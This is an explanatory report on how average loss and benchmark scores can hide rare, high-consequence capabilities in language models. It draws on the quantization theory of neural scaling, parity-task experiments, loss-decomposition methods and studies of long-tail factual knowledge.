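# Why average loss and benchmark scores can hide rare but consequential AI capabilities

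## What do average scores measure, and what is a rare critical capability?

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Their developers track progress mainly through averages, such as a model's average error in predicting a large body of text or the share of questions it answers correctly on a standard test. These averages are useful guides to how strong a model is in general, but weaker guides to any single ability, because each ability affects an average in proportion to how often it comes up.

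A rare critical capability is an ability that has large consequences, good or bad, once a model has it. It is rare because the model seldom uses it, tests seldom cover it, or few attempts reveal it. Examples would be breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, or proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

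Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

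A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, for how loss falls as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data or more computing power. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured one such law on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.083, so each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by a little under 6%. The largest model they tested deviated from this trend.

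Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its main score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, note that evaluators who use a plain average assume, usually without saying so, that every question is equally informative about what the model can do.

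Developers' safety policies, by contrast, deal with abilities one at a time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites a typical example, the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Such thresholds already affect decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company that must act on one ability therefore needs to know how far its average scores would reveal that ability.

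### Four senses of "rare"

An ability can be rare in the training text. Token frequencies give an idea of the range. In *TIDE* (2026), the rarest group of tokens has a frequency of about 8 in a billion and the most common group about 8 in a thousand, a millionfold difference. Skills are not tokens, but a skill that helps only with unusual tokens applies to a similarly small share of the text, so it has little effect on mean pretraining loss. A model can still have plenty of examples to learn it from. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a skill relevant to one token in a million would have come up about 300,000 times.

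An ability can also be rare among test items, whether or not it is rare in ordinary text, and then the benchmark score misses it. Test writers need not choose questions in the proportions found in ordinary text. Competition mathematics, for example, makes up a large part of AI benchmarks, though it is a tiny part of what people write. Other abilities are rarely or never tested, either because nobody thought to test them or because a realistic test would be expensive or dangerous to run.

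Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and some abilities may appear in only a small fraction of attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) studies an output event with a rate of about 2.2 in 100,000, as estimated by direct sampling. At that rate, a tester would need about 46,000 attempts on average to see the event once, and would have a 2% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts. An ability this rare would have an average success rate that rounds to zero, but someone who can cheaply run the model many thousands of times and automatically check which attempts worked could still obtain a success.

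Finally, an ability can be rare in actual use because hardly anyone asks for it, even if the model succeeds every time. Averages over everyday traffic, such as mean user ratings or the share of requests completed, then barely reflect it. Jo and Wilson compare this to an algorithm that screens for a rare disease. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99.9% accurate but detects no cases. Medical statisticians therefore look at recall, the share of real cases that the test finds, and precision, the share of positive results that are correct.

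One ability can be rare in some of these senses and common in others. Writing code that exploits security flaws may be an example. Public text contains a good deal of such code and benchmarks test for it, but few users ever ask for an attack on a real system. The remedies also differ, since adding test questions helps with an ability that few tests cover but does little for one that appears in one attempt in 46,000.

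### Frequency weights and consequence weights

The mismatch is easy to state in symbols. Suppose, to keep things simple, that predicting each token depends on at most one skill. Let p_k be the use frequency of skill k, the share of tokens on which it helps, and let ℓ_k be the model's mean loss on those tokens. The overall mean loss is then

L = Σ p_k ℓ_k

with the sum running over all skills. Michaud and colleagues write expected loss in this form in their quantization model, a theory that divides a network's knowledge into discrete pieces. If the model learns skill k and its loss on the relevant tokens drops by d_k, the mean drops by p_k × d_k.

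Concern about harm or benefit follows a different sum. Let s_k be 1 if the model has skill k and 0 if it does not, and let h_k stand for the size of the consequences of having it. The total is

C = Σ h_k s_k

and learning skill k raises it by h_k. The consequence h_k appears nowhere in the loss, and the frequency p_k appears nowhere in the second sum unless frequent use is itself what makes the skill important.

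Suppose two skills reduce loss equally on the tokens where they apply. The first helps on one token in a hundred and has a consequence of 1; the second helps on one token in a million and has a consequence of 1,000. Learning the first lowers the mean loss 10,000 times as much, although the second matters 1,000 times as much. Frequency and importance don't always diverge like this; reading comprehension, for example, is both common and important. Whether the two agree in general is an empirical question that can't be answered from the definition of the loss.

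The formulas simplify reality. Most tokens draw on several skills at once, and the harm that one skill makes possible often depends on what other skills the model has and what safeguards surround it. These complications make h_k harder to estimate, but they don't bring it closer to p_k.

Developers can choose other weights. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes the standard loss as the special case in which every token has a weight of 1, and proposes heavier weights for words that are distinctive of the passage where they occur. Distinctiveness is still a statistical property of text, whereas weighting an ability by its consequences would require someone to judge what that ability could do in the world.

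### How small the traces are

A skill that matters on only one token in a million might reduce the loss on that token by 3 nats. This makes the correct token about twenty times as likely, for example by raising its probability from 4.5% to 90%. But the mean loss falls by only 3 divided by a million, or 0.000003 nats.

For comparison, OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main evaluation text, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Differences in tokens and units make the comparison rough, but the gap of 0.08 is more than ten thousand times the new skill's effect on average loss. A model would have to gain roughly 3,300 such skills at once to change the second decimal place. A bigger test set does not help much. Michaud and colleagues evaluated the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens,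 and a one-in-a-million skill would be relevant to about ten of them.

The second calculation uses a benchmark of 10,000 questions, 20 of which require a particular skill. An old model scores 0% on those 20 questions and a new model scores 50%. The ten additional correct answers add 0.1 percentage point to the overall score.

That gain is smaller than the chance variation in the score from using a limited sample of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators report the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation. For a model with 80% accuracy on 10,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 point. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the correct standard error can be over three times larger.

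Comparing two models question by question is more sensitive, since both face the same items. If ten new successes were the only difference between the models, they would stand out clearly, but usually many other answers change too. If 300 of those turn from wrong to right and 300 from right to wrong, chance variation in the net result is about 24 questions, more than twice the gain of ten. The problem also extends beyond tiny slices of a test. In one public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. Some questions are also faulty. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. At that rate, a 10,000-question test would have 650 faulty questions, compared with 20 that test the skill.

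Scoring the 20 questions separately makes the jump from 0% to 50% obvious, but a score based on so few questions is uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the usual formula gives a score of 0 out of 20 a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, yet a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 questions about 5% of the time.

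Averaging can also hide a mistake within a single answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved, for a wide class of models, that if a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with near-certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. They tested this with a long run of zeros that ends in a one. The model copies the zeros but gets the last digit wrong. The longer the string, the less that one mistake raises the average loss.

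### Long documents as a measured case

Fang and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary models when they investigated why perplexity was a poor guide to how well models use information from far back in a long document. In one test, a model must recall a number from an earlier line and reply with a full sentence. Most of the sentence repeats the question, and the model needs the document only for the number.

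To find the equivalent of that number in natural text, they measured how much better a strong model predicted each token when given all the preceding text rather than only the most recent part. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended heavily on distant text. Across nine models, ordinary perplexity had a correlation of −0.18 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Perplexity on only the tokens that depended heavily on distant text had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect match between lower perplexity and higher scores. Nine models is a small sample, but the contrast was similar on two other benchmarks.

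Once the slice had been defined, it could be forecast. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to the loss on such tokens in small models, and it predicted the results of models more than three times as large with an average error below 2%. The slice has to fit the ability in question, however, and a special slice is not always better than the plain average. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared strategies for writing out reasoning, ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82, while two key-token versions had 0.60 and 0.62, perhaps because the texts were short.

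### The case for trusting the average

One network learns all of a model's abilities from the same data, and they tend to improve together. A model that predicts ordinary text better is usually better at most other things too, and scores on different benchmarks are largely correlated. If rare abilities follow the same pattern, the average score could still help predict them, even though the two calculations show that a new skill barely changes that average.

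There is good evidence for this view. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity consistently goes with better results on practical tasks for short texts, but that the link is much weaker for long ones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using loss as a basis for limits on AI development, but still considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki goes further and proposes loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

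Those figures tie a consequential ability, mathematics, to a level of average loss, but the link was found by looking back at a model that already had the ability. The forecast for the next range does not name the abilities to expect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar objection to OpenAI's chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. An average can rank models correctly from weaker to stronger without showing what the next one will be able to do.

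## How can a smooth loss curve be made of sudden gains?

As language models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth, fairly predictable curve, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain both observations. In this model, a network has either learned a piece of knowledge or it has not. Learning one piece lowers the average loss slightly, and a curve made of thousands of these small drops looks smooth.

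They call each piece a quantum, by analogy with Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. The theory is unrelated to quantum physics, and to the engineering practice of storing a network's numbers at lower precision, also called quantization.

### Three hypotheses

The theory starts from the hypothesis that predicting text breaks down into a countable list of quanta, and that a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.

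It then assumes that well-trained networks learn quanta in a common order, starting with those that reduce the average loss most. A larger network, or one with more training data, learns more quanta in the same order.

The remaining hypothesis is that use frequencies follow a power law. For the quantum at place k on the list, the frequency is:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that controls how quickly the frequencies fall, and the constant ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, makes them add up to 1. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution, and word counts in ordinary text roughly follow it. With α = 0.5, the hundredth quantum helps 1/1000 as often as the first. With α = 0.083, it helps about 1/150 as often, so rare skills make up a much larger part of the total.

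Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, suggest that skills follow a power law because of the way they build on one another. A few basic routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere. Specialised skills, such as fixing a loop that runs one time too many, are far more numerous, but each is rarely needed. If the number of skills grows and their typical frequency shrinks at suitably matched rates as skills become more specialised, they follow a power law. This explanation still assumes that the rates match, but that is a looser assumption than the power law itself.

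### From separate skills to a power law

The derivation relies on the simplifying assumptions that each example is monogenic, meaning it depends on at most one quantum, and that every quantum reduces the loss from b to a on the examples where it applies. The term "monogenic" comes from genetics, where it describes a trait that depends on a single gene.

Once a network has learned the first n quanta, its mean loss is

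L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because all the frequencies add up to 1, this can be rewritten as

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The first term, a, is the loss that remains even when the network has learned everything. The second is the reducible loss, which equals the share of examples that need a skill the network still lacks, multiplied by how much that skill would lower the loss on those examples.

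An integral gives a good approximation to the sum of the remaining frequencies:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^−α, because the frequencies fall with exponent α + 1 and adding them up for all skills beyond place n reduces the exponent by one. The total follows a smooth power law even if the model learns each skill all at once.

The power law depends less than it might seem on the assumption that all skills help equally. Michaud and colleagues also considered a case where a network without a skill can only guess by frequency, so rarer skills start from a higher loss. The power law then has an extra logarithmic factor, which matters less as n grows. In another variant, each skill multiplies the probability of the right answer by a fixed factor, and the power law is unchanged.

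### How parameters and data limit the number of skills

Nobody can count a network's quanta directly, so the theory has to relate n to things that developers control. For parameter count, it assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/c quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. If this is right, the exponent of 0.083 measured on the Pythia models is an estimate of α.

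Data sets a different limit. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill before it can learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_n examples of skill n, so the network can learn that skill only if

D ≥ τ / p_n

If τ were 100, a skill that helps on one example in 82,600 would need about 8.3 million training examples. With D training examples, the last skill the model can learn is number n, where n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The reducible loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), more slowly than it falls with parameters, because each new skill is rarer and takes more data to learn.

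The same exponent applies when a network sees every example only once and training time is the limit, provided that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Michaud and colleagues compared the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents with published scaling studies, but the results were too messy to confirm the relation or rule it out.

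In this version parameters and data act as separate limits, whereas in practice a larger network also learns more from the same data. A later version by Michaud combines them:

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

where E is the floor and A and B are fitted constants. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula to 20 combinations of model size and data, using small language models that read a limited body of text repeatedly. Its typical error was 0.013, about half that of the widely used Chinchilla formula, which simply adds one term for parameters and one for data. A looser variant with an extra fitted constant reduced the error to 0.008. These results support the way the theory combines the two limits, but they do not show that skills are discrete, since a gradual process could produce the same average curve.

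### An earlier theory based on memorising

The nearest forerunner is a simpler model by Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*. His learner only memorises. It sees a stream of items with labels, remembers every pair, and makes an error only when an item is new. If item i has frequency θ_i, the expected error after D examples is

Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

Each term is the chance that item i is absent from the first D examples and appears in the next one. Biologists face an equivalent problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet recorded.

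Most of the error comes from items with a frequency of about 1/D, which are just rare enough that the learner may have missed them. If the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent α + 1, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues later derived for data. With α = 0.1, the error falls as D^(−0.091). Hutter also tested the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book. The error followed a power law reasonably well, but eventually fell faster because a finite text runs out of new words.

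Hutter's learner acquires a skill from one example, while learning a quantum takes τ examples, usually many. Because a single sighting depends on luck, individual learning curves are noisier in Hutter's model, although he showed that a running average of the errors settles down even within a single run. Hutter also left out the size of the network. Michaud and colleagues added that limit and tested their theory on real networks. Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but thought it captured a true reason why error falls as a power law of the amount of data.

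### How little one skill changes the loss

The quantization model makes it possible to calculate how visible a new skill should be in the average. Learning quantum n lowers the mean loss by (b − a) × p_n. Dividing this by the reducible loss cancels both b − a and the zeta constant, which leaves

fractional fall in reducible loss ≈ α / n

This result is calculated from the model, not measured. The table applies the same calculation to a few cases. Its fourth column gives the remaining reducible loss as a share of the reducible loss of a network with no quanta.

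| α | Place on the list (n) | The skill helps on one example in | Reducible loss remaining | Fall on learning the skill, in parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 100 | 1,850 | 65% | 830 |
| 0.083 | 10,000 | 271,000 | 44% | 8.3 |
| 0.083 | 1,000,000 | 40 million | 30% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 82,600 | 2.4% | 500 |

Learning the ten-thousandth skill lowers the reducible loss by about 8 parts in a million with the exponent from the Pythia models. Learning the thousandth skill with α = 0.5 lowers it by 0.05%, which is easier to detect but still small for an entirely new ability.

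The result does not depend much on the assumption that all skills help equally. If rarer skills start from a higher loss, as in the frequency-guessing case, learning the ten-thousandth skill lowers the loss by a larger absolute amount. But the unlearned skills also account for more loss, so the fractional fall is about 4 parts in a million instead of 8.

Each new skill lowers the loss only slightly, but the reductions add up. Going from 10,000 skills to 20,000 lowers the reducible loss by about 5.6% and, under the theory's assumptions, requires twice as many parameters. A developer who saw only the loss would record a modest improvement, even though the network had doubled its number of skills. Halving the reducible loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills.

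### An experiment with artificial skills

Michaud and colleagues tested whether networks can behave like this by building a task in which they knew every skill and its frequency. The task uses parity, which is 0 if a set of binary digits contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. Parity suits this test because partial knowledge is useless, so someone who knows two of the three relevant digits can guess the answer no better than someone who knows none.

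The task, called multitask sparse parity, combines 500 such problems. Each input has 500 control digits followed by 100 task digits. Exactly one control digit is switched on, and it indicates which subtask to solve. Every subtask has its own set of three task digits, chosen randomly from 161,700 possible sets, and the network has to discover which three from examples alone.

The subtasks followed a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, so the most common one made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,400. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In separate runs, they varied the amount of training data from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

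Mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, as network width, training time and data increased. But loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and each subtask had a rough minimum network size or amount of data below which the network failed to learn it. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results for width were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

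The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. The theory predicted that loss would fall with training time at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected. The fitted relation implies that a subtask one-hundredth as common took about 42 times as long, rather than the predicted 100 times. For data, the number of subtasks learned followed the prediction, but the researchers stopped training when average test loss was lowest, sometimes before the network had learned its last subtasks. So even here, using average loss to decide when to stop could leave a network without some of its rarest skills.

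Minniti and colleagues reproduced the basic result with 64 parity tasks and found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical single task. The network usually, but not always, learned more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between how common a task was and how late the network learned it.

These experiments show that smooth averages can hide sudden gains in a real neural network. They cannot show that language works the same way, because the researchers built in both the separate skills and the power law. Testing whether language models learn in separate pieces requires evidence from language models.

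### Why learning looks sudden

Michaud and colleagues assumed sudden learning without deriving it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues supplied a mechanism for the parity task in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). They replaced the network with a simplified version in which each skill's strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each layer of a two-layer network. When either number grows, the other grows faster. A skill that starts near zero therefore makes almost no visible progress for a long time, then improves rapidly and levels off.

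As a fraction of full strength, skill k follows the curve

1 / (1 + m e^(−r p_k T))

where T is training time and m and r are constants that all the skills share. The frequency p_k appears only in the product p_k T, so every skill traces the same S-shaped curve, stretched out in proportion to its rarity. A skill half as common takes twice as long.

The researchers adjusted one constant to fit a real network learning a single skill, then used the result to predict when a network would learn each of five skills. The predictions matched well for training time, amount of data and network width. With their setting of α = 0.6, the fifth skill is about one-thirteenth as common as the first, so it should take about thirteen times as long to learn. The same approach worked for the timing of skills in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Sudden gains can therefore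 be predictable, at least for someone who already knows what the skills are and how often each one comes up.

Smooth loss curves in real networks could also come from gradual learning. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. Language models usually improve gradually on a given token, which they explain by treating most tokens as polygenic, meaning that several quanta affect the prediction. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Other theories derive power laws from smooth approximation of patterns in the data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* treats smooth approximation and discrete skills as two cases of a more general theory.

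### What the loss would reveal if the theory were exactly right

Under this theory, if networks always learned skills in the same order, average loss would determine exactly how many skills a network had, and the ordered list would show which ones. A rare dangerous skill would always appear at the same loss. This gives some theoretical support to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a common yardstick.

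In practice the reading would be very imprecise, because the loss changes so slowly with n. With α = 0.083, an error of 1% in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 12% in n, or 1,200 skills out of 10,000. Reducible loss is hard to measure to within 1%, since it depends on an estimate of the floor that no model can go below. Nobody has the ordered list of skills either, and even in the parity experiments the networks only roughly followed the expected order.

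The list would also not show which skills are consequential, since a skill's place on it depends only on how much the skill helps prediction. If harmful skills were scattered evenly through the list, a network that went from 10,000 skills to 20,000 would have about twice as many harmful ones, while its reducible loss would fall by 5.6%. The loss curve would be identical if only one skill mattered and it was number 15,000.

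### When skills depend on one another

The original theory treats quanta as independent, so the order in which a network learns them depends only on their frequency. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) calls this one of the theory's main limitations, since people and networks often have to learn simple things before harder ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the methods for finding quanta in a trained network often produce groups that do not match any skill a person would recognise.

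Dependence between skills changes when each one is learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a domino effect, in which a network starts to learn some skills just as it finishes learning others. This can happen because one skill builds on another or merely because the skills differ in frequency, so the pattern alone does not prove a dependence.

Minniti and colleagues add dependence between skills to the theory. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows) divided by its frequency. In their example, computing the eighth power of a number may be difficult to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. If earlier learning makes a skill ten times easier, the network learns it as soon as it would if the skill were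 ten times more common.

This weakens the link between how rare an ability is and how late it appears. A skill that almost never comes up in training could still appear early if the network has already learned nearly everything it needs from more common text. Its effect on the average loss would be just as small as if it had appeared late.

### When the training data changes

The frequencies depend on the training text, which developers choose. Minniti and colleagues show that changing the frequencies can change the order in which a network learns tasks, even when the tasks stay the same. They used simpler "parent" parity tasks and "child" tasks whose answers combine a parent's answer with something new. The network learned the parents first when the child tasks were only slightly more common, but it learned most of the children first when they were five times as common, apparently by finding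 a direct route to their answers.

Under the original theory, with α = 0.083, the ten-thousandth most common skill helps on about one token in 271,000. If a developer adds enough specialised text to make the skill ten times as common, it still helps on fewer than 40 tokens in a million, but it now ranks about 1,200th and takes only a tenth as much training data to learn. Learning it still lowers the average loss on the original mix of text by no more than before. Two networks could therefore have almost the same loss on a standard evaluation text while only one had the skill.

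## Do real language models learn in separate pieces?

Ordinary text, unlike the parity task, doesn't come with a list of skills, so testing the theory on a language model means identifying the skills as well as tracking how the model learns them. The evidence so far is mixed. Small language models learn some abilities abruptly, but most predictions improve gradually.

### Token by token in the Pythia models

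In their 2023 study, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but the remaining losses were spread over a wide range. If every token depended on one skill, and every skill cut the loss from one fixed level to another, the losses would instead form two clumps, one for learned and one for unlearned skills.

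The tokens with near-zero loss contributed little to the mean loss. Most of the mean came from tokens with a loss of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Average loss is therefore most sensitive to tokens that the model still predicts badly. Raising a token's probability from 0.1% to 1% lowers its loss by 2.3 nats, although the model would still almost never write that token. The loss falls by only 0.7 nats when the probability rises from 50% to 99%, even though the model would then write the token almost every time instead of half the time.

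The researchers also plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. On some tokens it fell sharply between one size and the next, as expected for monogenic tokens. On most tokens, classed as polygenic, it fell at several sizes. The polygenic category makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small drops at different sizes can add up to any smooth decline.

The sharp drops are not conclusive either. The analysis used one training run per model size, so some of the drops could come from chance differences between runs. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They also raised a more basic doubt, that larger networks might learn in a completely different way instead of adding new skills to the ones smaller networks have.

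### Sorting tokens by their gradients

The same researchers used gradients to look for the skills themselves. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describe how the loss on that token would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a network uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions.

The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted with more than about 90% confidence. They measured the angle between the gradients for each pair of tokens, then used a standard clustering method to sort the tokens into groups, 400 in their main example. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of different numbers that each continued a sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, which the model had usually predicted for the same reason each time.

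If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law that the theory assumes for use frequencies. Given the measured scaling exponent of 0.083, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

The two values agree within that margin, but the margin is wide, allowing α to be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the number of skills would cut the reducible loss by 3% at the lower end of that range and by 26% at the upper end. Some of the curves were not clean power laws, and a simulation with enough noise produced similar shapes. The sample was also too small to provide evidence about very rare skills, since a skill relevant to one token in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 tokens.

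### A breakthrough large enough to see

Grammar is a clearer case of sudden learning. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on, come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun.

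This specialisation appeared within a short period of training, and the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon after the internal structure formed, the model began to improve quickly at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The sequence was similar in three training runs, and the jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

They then tested whether the structure was necessary by adding a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, the model failed to develop the more complex grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence than a kink in a curve because it connects an abrupt internal change to an ability that depends on it.

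But grammar matters in almost every sentence, so a sudden improvement in it shows up in the average loss. The breakthroughs that researchers notice in loss curves are therefore mostly in common skills.

### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to search for the others. The method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides changes in loss both by example and by direction of movement in the network's parameters.

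A network with nine million parameters can be thought of as a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves the point. At regular intervals, POLCA finds a direction in which the loss curves sharply, at right angles to the directions already found, and adds it to a list. Sharp curvature suggests that moving that way affects an important distinction. The researchers drop directions along which the average loss rises over training, since these mostly reflect the network bouncing back and forth.

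POLCA then estimates how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along each direction. For example x and direction b, the main term is

(b · g_x) × (b · Δθ)

where g_x is the gradient for that example and Δθ is the movement of the parameters between two saved versions of the network. The first factor is the slope of the loss along b and the second is the distance the network moved along b. A correction accounts for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the distance is 0.1, this direction contributes a fall of 0.2. Another direction might contribute a rise of 0.15 at the same time, so that the example's total loss falls by only 0.05.

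Adding these contributions over time gives every example a separate curve for each direction. The method then groups examples with similarly shaped curves, one direction at a time. A token can therefore belong to several groups, so the method can include the polygenic tokens that gradient clustering had to leave out.

The researchers first tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew the task involved at least two kinds of skill: working out each digit of the answer and carrying a one from the column to the right. Ordinary loss curves separated the digits well, but didn't separate sums that needed a carry from those that didn't.

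| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change split by individual parameter | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A hidden breakthrough here means one that begins after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. Since roughly half of all columns in random sums produce a carry, the 51.4% from ordinary loss curves is little better than chance. The 97.3% is the homogeneity of the best group, not a typical one, and POLCA has more chances to produce a good group because it regroups the tokens for every direction. Still, one of the first two directions alone gave a group in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry.

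Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" when they appeared after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital of France", moved opposite to the loss for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

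These results show that a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes in how a network learns, but they are weaker evidence of abrupt changes in what it can do. In the Wikipedia model, the total loss on the grouped tokens was often smooth even when the loss along one direction changed suddenly, so other directions must have offset or blurred the jump. A user who tested the model on those tokens might have seen only steady progress.

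The method is also hard to apply to large models. Finding the directions takes a lot of computation, and the curves require copying the network often, every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment. The researchers think directions that take less computation to find would work nearly as well, but they note that a single direction may mix several concepts. They consider the best choice of directions an open question.

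### How often a model needs to see a fact

Rarity is easier to study with facts, because researchers can search the training text for them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents and concluded that the link between document count and accuracy was partly causal.

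This supports the idea that models learn common things first, but it does not show that they learn each fact all at once. Accuracy would rise gradually with the number of documents whether the model learned each fact suddenly, at its own threshold, or learned every fact gradually.

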